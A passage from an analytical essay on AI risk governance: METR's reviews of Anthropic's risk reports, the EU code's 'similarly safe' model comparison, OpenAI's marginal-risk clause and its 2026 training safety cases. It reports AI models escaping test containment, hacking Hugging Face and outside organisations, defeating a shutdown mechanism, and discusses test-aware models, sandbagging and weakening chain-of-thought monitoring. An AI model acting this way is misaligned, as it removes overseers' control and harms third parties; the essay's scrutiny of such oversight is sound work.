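Anthropic changed the report during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR's remaining recommendations included better tracking of incidents, more tests and changes to how Anthropic filters training data.

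### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 is dated 11 February 2026. METR received a revised version on 3 March and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match it. On 12 March, METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, so readers can see what it thought of Anthropic's original argument. Reviewing only the corrected version would have made the original look better than it was. For the reviews, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

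In February Anthropic also published the first of its general Risk Reports, which cover several kinds of danger. One section argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

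The argument drew on a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. If all 20 employees in a hypothetical sample say that a model can't replace a researcher, the share of all employees who would disagree could still be 14 per cent, since there is about a 5 per cent chance that the sample would include none of them (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

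METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI might greatly speed up research while people still did some of the work, which could also be dangerous.

From the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release. METR's tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. The lack of reports is better evidence here than the Nimrod's 30 years of flying was, because many people were using Opus 4.6, and a model that could automate a whole field of research would probably show this ability often. But Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it released the model. In February the claim was apparently true but the argument for it was inadequate, so anyone the argument convinced then was right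 partly by luck.

METR recommended a larger survey with more precise questions, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. As in March, it published a second review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. It covers February to July and is 186 pages long, according to a security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons because it discovered that a safety filter had had a gap for eleven months. According to the blog, the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but METR reports that Anthropic called that risk "very low" in February.

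If Anthropic had been defending a safety case with the top-level claim that misalignment risk is very low, the case would have failed in August. The company would have had to add safeguards, stop using the models or persuade someone to accept a weaker claim. With a risk report, it could record the higher risk and keep using the models. This makes it easier to be honest, but the rating by itself doesn't stop anything.

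The argument had also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, which no longer include the pilot's claim that the model is unreliable at complex tasks. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from misalignment it knows about is low. It considers severe hidden misalignment affecting everything a model does "very unlikely". If a model did have it, Anthropic thinks safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

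Four lines of evidence support "very unlikely": experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed adversarial training, an examination of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion comes from combining them, so it depends on how independent they are.

Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 50 per cent, and each line of evidence is three times as likely to be reassuring if the model is not misaligned as if it is. One reassuring line lowers the chance to 25 per cent. Four independent ones lower it to 1/(1 + 3⁴), or about 1.2 per cent, but if the other three only repeat the first, it stays at 25 per cent. The real evidence is somewhere between these two cases, since a model that recognises tests could mislead both the people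 testing it and those who rely on experience with similar models. Anthropic lists this as one way its conclusion could be wrong: the model may be more aware of tests than Anthropic believes.

The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review might catch mistakes, but Claude's approval would be poor evidence, because a misaligned model could have its own reasons to approve.

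METR reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic had since promised to independent evaluators. Anthropic could have redacted any of the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

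A company's power to veto reviews affects what readers can infer from the published ones, even if the company has never used it. If a company would block harsh reviews, the published ones will be favourable on average, even if the reviewers mean everything they write. METR's critical review in May is some evidence that Anthropic would not block harsh reviews.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR examined automated research, the subject of its complaint in May, much more closely. In July Anthropic had put a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect, with a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) gives the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase must plausibly be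 due to AI doing that research.

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, which METR could also read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

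The public sentence may have been true, but it left out a doubt that was in the private version. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader who knew of the doubt would have realised that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold. These positions are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high. A company whose models have crossed it can still be fairly safe, but should be preparing stronger precautions.

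Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a separate study, which METR published the same day, of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers.

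METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Anthropic's February argument had left out this kind of partial automation.

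Anthropic moved towards METR's view in stages. Just before METR published its study, the company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought the public findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic amended its share filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

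### Does writing a safety case distort a developer's thinking?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) that developers should publish reports like Anthropic's. One reason Greenblatt gives is that making safety cases would harm a developer's thinking. This worry resembles Leveson's about confirmation bias, but it applies to the whole company. If a company can release a model only after arguing that it is safe, employees who want the release have a reason to believe the argument, and a colleague who finds a flaw delays the release. Employees writing a risk report can state that the risk has increased without blocking the release.

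Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes a badly made safety case. Engineers who make one properly collect evidence about risk throughout development, including evidence that the system is dangerous, and use it to change the design. On this view, a developer that maintains a proper safety case already has everything it needs for a risk report.

This fairly describes what the method requires, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what a company would do under commercial pressure, as the Nimrod's safety case shows. Greenblatt's concern is about the end of the process, when a developer that had collected risk evidence for a year would still have to argue that the total risk was acceptable.

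Anthropic's reports suggest that a company can still be biased in its own favour when its report doesn't have to meet a bar. Anthropic counted the missing survey answer as a "no" and stated that acceleration was below a factor of two, and both made its position look better. These are only two examples, and Anthropic also raised its own risk ratings in August, which supports Greenblatt's view. But thresholds such as the factor of two also act as a bar, because a company that must take new precautions above a certain figure has a reason to report a slightly lower one, whether it calls the document a safety case or a risk report.

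A developer could give the two jobs to separate teams. One would estimate the risk without knowing what level managers would accept, and the other would use that estimate to argue that a particular release meets a fixed standard. If the estimate made the argument impossible, everyone could see whether the estimate or the argument had to change.

### What readers can conclude from evidence they can't see

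Anthropic redacted parts of several documents before they became public. METR judged the redactions in the pilot report by four criteria: how extensive they were, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were good, whether they balanced secrecy and openness fairly, and whether they affected any point on which METR disagreed. The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one in the text. The only redacted information that mattered to METR's assessment was an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold both, but asked it to tell readers that this information existed, and Anthropic did so.

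When an author leaves out evidence without marking the omission, readers can't tell that anything is missing. The February Risk Report relied partly on non-public evidence omitted this way, and METR's updated review (2026) did not assess whether Anthropic was right to exclude it. In its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. Readers can't check that statement, but it is still useful because METR would have to lie to mislead them.

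The study of acceleration was a much harder case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks that might slow research down. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

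The public evidence leaves considerable doubt about how much progress had sped up. Anthropic's combined benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and a comparison using models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could believe that progress had sped up without being convinced that its pace had doubled.

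Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. There is therefore little reason to think the hidden evidence settles the question.

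Readers have only METR's word about the hidden evidence, which limits how confident they can be. Suppose a reader is undecided about whether progress has doubled, and thinks that METR, after seeing everything, would give the right answer nine times out of ten. METR's verdict then raises the reader's confidence in its answer to 90 per cent. Even if the hidden evidence is overwhelming, the verdict can't raise it further, because the reader can't tell whether METR based the verdict on overwhelming evidence or made a mistake.

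Hidden evidence also changes which objections a critic can make. Nevada's experts could attack the model of Yucca Mountain assumption by assumption. A critic of METR's study can't undercut evidence that nobody has described, and can only ask whether METR is competent and independent. METR disclosed several facts that bear on this:

- It took no payment from Anthropic, but used free access to Anthropic's models for the work.
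- One member of its team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, and received and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.
- Criticising redactions could cost METR access to companies in future.
- Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion.

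The dropped check withheld more than a redaction would have, since this way even METR did not learn the answer.

The verdict is more credible because Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion implying that Anthropic had probably understated its progress and crossed its own threshold. A conclusion is less likely to result from censorship if it embarrasses the company that could have censored it. However, the finding was not purely embarrassing, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and rapid progress may appeal to investors.

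The simplest way to raise the limit on readers' confidence is to show the hidden evidence to a second reviewer. If that reviewer were also right nine times out of ten, made mistakes independently of METR and reached the same verdict, readers' confidence would rise from 90 to about 99 per cent. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report in November 2026. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out giving it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

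Byrne is right about that distinction. But members of parliament would need expert help to judge the documents they received and find any mistakes in them. A committee that only confirmed that the documents exist would add little.

### Stating how much a review can support

METR's reviews all have the same name, but some can support much stronger conclusions than others. Its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 had a thin basis, since METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran only a few tests itself (METR, 2026). METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording.

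| Review | Main basis | What METR largely took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, samples of test data, interviews | Answers to its checklist |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days of access to the model | Most of the scores |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The evidence that Anthropic cited |
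| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Eleven weeks with staff and internal data | That Anthropic had not held back anything relevant |

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes a scale for such differences. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, rank audits by rigor. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. The next two levels require progressively deeper access and less trust in the developer. At AAL-4, auditors continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive them.

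The scale makes it easier to state how much weight a reviewer's agreement deserves. "METR agrees that the risk is low" could mean that METR found no fault in what Anthropic wrote, or that it looked for contrary evidence in the company's files and found none. Under a scale like this, METR would have to specify which. None of the four reviews in the table is near the top level, since each covered a limited period and depended on Anthropic's cooperation. An auditor at the fourth level would not have let Anthropic drop the check on computing power.

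A rigorous audit may find that a model is dangerous, so a high assurance level would not mean that the model is safe. It also would not show how much readers can verify for themselves. METR had its deepest access in the study of acceleration, which is also where Anthropic withheld most of the important evidence from the public. An auditor would therefore need to publish its verdict with both the assurance level and how much of the supporting evidence readers can check.

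## The EU code of practice: judging one model against another

Anthropic wrote its risk reports under its own policy. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks that come with these models' abilities. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to show they have done this. Its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, includes a rule for deciding whether one model is about as safe as another.

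Developers choose whether to sign the code. A company that does not sign has to comply in some other way, as the lawyer Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the European Commission, this chapter of the code matters only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk. Signatories must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

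### The Model Report and the developer's own limits

A signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, a Model Report for each model it puts on the European market. The report is close to a safety case because the developer gives a "detailed justification" for regarding the model's systemic risks as acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Those conditions are potential defeaters, and if one occurs, the developer has reason to update the report.

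The developer must also include every test result relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This makes it harder to leave out failures, though the developer still decides which tests are relevant.

The developer, not an official, sets the acceptable level of risk. For each of the four risks, the developer defines measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains how it uses them to keep the risk acceptable. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the middle tier removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the top tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

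The developer must apply its criteria with a safety margin that allows for later gains in ability, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get round. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Suppose a developer's limit is success on 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model succeeds on 40 per cent. If better software usually adds 8 percentage points within a year, and testers usually miss another 5, the developer should treat the score as 53 per cent and the model as over the limit. OpenAI describes a cruder margin, in which it treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out.

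The developer also decides whether to go ahead. It may do so only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it doesn't need the AI Office's approval. The Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. A model can therefore be in use across Europe before any official has read the argument for its safety, whereas a British oil platform may not operate until HSE has accepted its safety case.

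### The test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

Some duties are lighter if a developer can show that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than another one. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. It starts by choosing a "safe reference model", for which the code sets three conditions:

- The model was on the market before the chapter came out. Otherwise, it must have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report.
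- The developer making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

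An older model can therefore qualify as a reference without a full assessment. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. One of these models could therefore serve as a reference before anyone has justified its risks to the AI Office. Its status would depend on nobody having found a serious problem with it, much as people assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

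The new model has to meet three further conditions:

- The developer foresees no "materially different" scenario in which the new model could cause this kind of harm.
- On relevant "light-weight benchmarks", which must be at least state of the art, the new model's scores are "all lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within "a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
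- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, safeguards or access to tools that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

Lower scores count as safer because the relevant benchmarks measure abilities that could do harm. The new model may not score higher on any of them, so the developer doesn't have to choose weights, as planners do when they compare waste sites on many criteria. An invented example shows the effect:

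| Model | Biology questions | Planning laboratory work | Average | Meets the condition on scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 60 | 50 | – |
| A | 38 | 59 | 48.5 | Yes |
| B | 20 | 66 | 43 | No |

Model B has the lowest average but fails because it is better at planning laboratory work. If B were the reference, the original reference model would fail too, because of its biology score. The rule can therefore leave two models unranked, and a company choosing between them would need another way to decide.

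Without a margin of error, hardly any model would pass. Suppose a developer trains a second model that is exactly as capable as the reference model and runs ten benchmarks on both. If chance alone decides which model scores higher on each benchmark, the second model has a 1/2¹⁰ probability, or about one in a thousand, of never scoring higher.

A developer whose model passes is exempt from several duties:

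- It need not have independent outside experts evaluate the model for that risk.
- After release, it need not give outside evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- It need not publish a summary of the Model Report.
- If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, it need not send the AI Office an updated report every six months.

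All four exemptions reduce what people outside the developer can test or read. This is reasonable if outsiders have already examined a very similar model, but they may never have examined a reference model from before July 2025. The developer must still write the Model Report, justify the comparison in it, run its own tests, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.

### Comparing models, not arguments

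The rule compares two models, not the arguments for their safety or anyone's confidence in those arguments. A newer reference model qualifies once its developer has found the risks acceptable and the AI Office has received the report, even if the argument in that report is weak and the Office has not endorsed it.

The comparison then becomes a deductive step in the new model's safety case. The reference model's risk is acceptable, and the new model's risk is no higher, so the new model's risk is acceptable too. By itself, this step can't justify more confidence in the new model than assessors have in the reference model. A developer that wants to justify more confidence needs evidence about the new model that doesn't depend on the reference model.

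Any flaw in the original argument also carries over. If the reference model did badly on its tests on purpose, a new model with equally low scores may be just as dangerous, and the safety argument for every other model that relied on the same reference is weakened too. The code partly allows for this. A serious incident involving the reference model is a ground for updating the new model's report. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or carry out the duties it had skipped. The developer still has a general duty to keep the risks acceptable during that time, so it can't wait six months to act if it learns that the new model is dangerous.

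### How small steps add up

"Negligible" and "minor" differences can accumulate. Suppose these terms allow each new model to be up to 5 per cent riskier than the last, and each model becomes the reference for the next. After ten steps, the risk could be about 63 per cent higher than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). If the developer instead compared every model with the original, the total increase could not exceed 5 per cent.

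The code prevents this drift only if a model that passed by comparison can't become a reference model itself. The text doesn't expressly settle this. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the "full" risk assessment, and a model that passed by comparison may have skipped the outside evaluation. If the reference model it was compared with later loses that status, the developer may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that the earlier assessment wasn't full. On this reading, a chain of comparisons ends after one step. A developer could argue that "full" means whatever the code required of that model after exemptions. The stricter reading fits the wording better, and the AI Office could confirm it in guidance.

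Even on the looser reading, risk can rise only so far, because a model that passes by comparison must still meet the developer's acceptance criteria. If the original model had half the maximum acceptable risk and each new model were 5 per cent riskier than the last, the fourteenth would be just below the maximum (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98) and the fifteenth would exceed it. The developer ought to notice this, but it would be relying on its own tests, since no outside evaluator would have had to examine any of the 15 models. The developer could also revise its tiers, though it would have to send the AI Office the new version and explain the change.

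A fixed reference model stops the drift but becomes less useful with time. Later models may have tools the old one lacked, and a benchmark that was hard for the old model may be too easy to distinguish between newer ones. The AI Office could instead let the reference model change and cap the total increase in risk. But a cap of 5 per cent over ten steps would allow only about 0.5 per cent per step, which is probably too little for any benchmark to detect. Requiring an outside evaluation of at least every third model would be more practical. If each step could add up to 5 per cent, the risk could then rise by at most about 16 per cent between evaluations (1.05³ ≈ 1.16).

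OpenAI's tiers avoid a similar problem by using a fixed date. A model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the "tools available in 2021". If OpenAI instead compared each model with the tools available at the time, each might look like a small improvement on the last, and none might ever reach the tier.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

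A developer that uses the code's comparison has to choose a reference model whose risks it has no reason to think unacceptable. Under a "marginal risk" clause, a developer can also take account of a rival's model that it considers dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has such a clause. It applies if another company releases a system with a high level of dangerous ability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, but only if three conditions hold:

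- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support this claim.

This wording dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

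The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve less once a similar model is available without them. Someone whom OpenAI refuses to help with a cyberattack can go to the rival. Keeping strict safeguards would still inconvenience legitimate users, such as security researchers who need to study attacks, and might prevent very little harm.

Two dangerous models can do more harm than one, because attackers may not know about a rival's model or may find it harder to use, and each model may be good at things the other can't do. Whether OpenAI's model adds a "meaningful" amount of risk therefore depends on what that word means, and OpenAI doesn't define it. Suppose the rival's model creates a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, and OpenAI's model adds 0.1 percentage points with strict safeguards or 0.3 with weaker ones. Relaxing the safeguards raises the total from 1.1 to 1.3 per cent,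 an increase of about 18 per cent. If the rival's model were ten times as dangerous, the same change would raise the total from 10.1 to 10.3 per cent, an increase of only 2 per cent. Judging the increase as a percentage of the total therefore makes weaker safeguards easier to justify when the rival is more reckless, even though relaxing them adds 0.2 points in both cases.

OpenAI says the last condition is there to avoid a race to the bottom. If every company followed it, none could relax its safeguards below those of the least careful company, but the others could all relax theirs almost to that level. Suppose three companies have safeguards that deserve scores of 90, 80 and 40. The first two may relax theirs to just above 40, which lowers the average from 70 to little more than 40. If a fourth company then enters the market with a score of 20, the other three may relax theirs to just above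 20.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether OpenAI's safeguards were more protective. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says it is very unclear what level of assurance against misuse OpenAI would consider sufficient. If so, a claim that its safeguards fall somewhat below its ordinary standard but still exceed a rival's is even less clear. The three conditions apply only when OpenAI formally adjusts the safeguards it requires. Its Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to release a model, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This part of the framework doesn't require a public acknowledgement.

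A signatory of the code couldn't use a rival's unprotected model as its safe reference model, because it would have reasonable grounds to think that model's risks unacceptable and would rarely know enough about it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its public summary for the code, has no marginal risk clause. The code does use marginal reasoning about theft. A developer need not meet the code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, whether or not the downloadable model is safe. This reasoning is stronger than that of OpenAI's marginal risk clause elsewhere, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

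### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Office can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect.

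On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. There were more than 30 recipients, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The answers on external evaluation could show the Office how often developers claim the exemption for similarly safe models.

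The Office has gone furthest with OpenAI and Anthropic, because of two incidents during tests in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company's blog post. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites.

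Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Signatories of the code accept that they should assess risks during development, but it is unclear whether that helps the Commission if the Act doesn't apply.

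The Office has not publicly ruled on whether the justification in any Model Report is good enough or whether any comparison with a reference model is valid. No developer appears to have published a Model Report that relies on such a comparison. This is weak evidence about how often developers use the rule, because they don't have to publish a report for a model that passes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "similarly safe or safer" status as a reason not to update a report after six months, but omits the code's requirement that the model pass for every risk the developer has identified.

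Only the AI Office receives the full justifications, so it is better placed than anyone else outside the companies to notice drift. It could record which reference model each developer used and occasionally have the newest model in a chain tested directly against the oldest.

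## OpenAI in 2026: safety cases for training, and California's law

The European code matters most when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI's worst incidents of 2026 happened before release, while it was still testing and training its models. Before the attack on Hugging Face, staff had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives about security. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives told them the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released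 on time.

In August OpenAI paused some of its training and began rewriting its safety rules. Most of the rules dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in a network filter and escaped from a restricted training environment. Its shutdown mechanism failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. On 28 September, it published guidelines on safety cases for training.

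### A safety case for a model that is still changing

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever earned a high score. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity. At the time, OpenAI was still writing a framework to turn the guidelines into fixed rules.

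The argument has to cover three kinds of protection, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site:

- Alignment training. Staff and software check the training data and the scoring, so that the model doesn't learn to cheat for a high score. They also track whether it recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
- Containment. Several layers of security surround both the environment where the model works and the computers that run it, and testers keep attacking them. OpenAI stores records of what the model did in a form that nobody can alter.
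- Monitoring. Automated systems look for known kinds of misbehaviour, and staff have to acknowledge urgent alerts within a set time.

A model gains abilities during the training run that its safety case covers, whereas an oil platform changes little between reviews. Suppose a case for a ten-week run relies on the claim that the model can't find an unknown flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off software environment it works in. Tests in the first week may support that claim, but the model may learn to find such flaws by the sixth week, even if the sandbox hasn't changed. The team therefore needs to forecast how fast the model will improve, or repeat the tests often enough to stay ahead of its improvement.

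OpenAI's later work shows that the worry is realistic. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes moving OpenAI's training and testing into an offline environment and setting its strongest models to attack it. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. This was a search for defeaters by skilled attackers, so finding and fixing these flaws is good evidence that the containment improved. It is weaker evidence that no flaws remain, because the model in training may become a better attacker than the models that tested the environment. A misaligned tester might also hide a flaw it found.

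Monitoring has a similar weakness. Developers rely heavily on checking a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", for signs of bad intentions. Tomek Korbak, who studied this at OpenAI, investigated why the reasoning of its Astra models had become less useful for monitoring. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak and two other former employees, Wang and Balesni, write that the "monitorability of frontier models is degrading". If they are right, a monitoring argument that was adequate for one model may not be adequate for its successor, even if the monitoring software is the same.

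### Who accepts the case

The training team defends its own safety case, but another employee must look for flaws in it, estimate the risk independently, and write up the results in a "dissent report". The training team must then respond. The report is in effect a short counter-case. Its author can see far more than the outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming case, but works for the company that wants the run to continue.

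The safety case then goes to senior managers, including the head or vice-president of the research division, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom has a veto. Vetoes make a missed flaw less likely than majority voting would. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw. Vetoes would then stop the run 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³), compared with 50 per cent under majority voting. Vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects a sound case one time in ten, vetoes stop about 27 per cent of sound runs, and majority voting stops about 3 per cent.

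That trade-off suits a company that would rather delay a safe run than continue a dangerous one. But the reviewers are not independent, because they read the same document, work under the same chief executive and presumably feel the same pressure to finish the model. If they tend to miss the same flaws, three vetoes may catch few more than one would. To counter the pressure, OpenAI wants to hold the managers in charge of a run accountable, in their performance reviews, for its safety case and any incidents.

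OpenAI does not need an outside regulator like HSE to accept its safety cases. It does want the cases to be visible to its Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and wants auditors to have enough access to check them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the nonprofit kept full control over safety and security decisions and must answer for how the company handled the summer's incident. On that view, the committee could overrule the managers. The accounts of the guidelines describe the committee's access to the cases but do not mention a duty to approve them.

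### By what criterion

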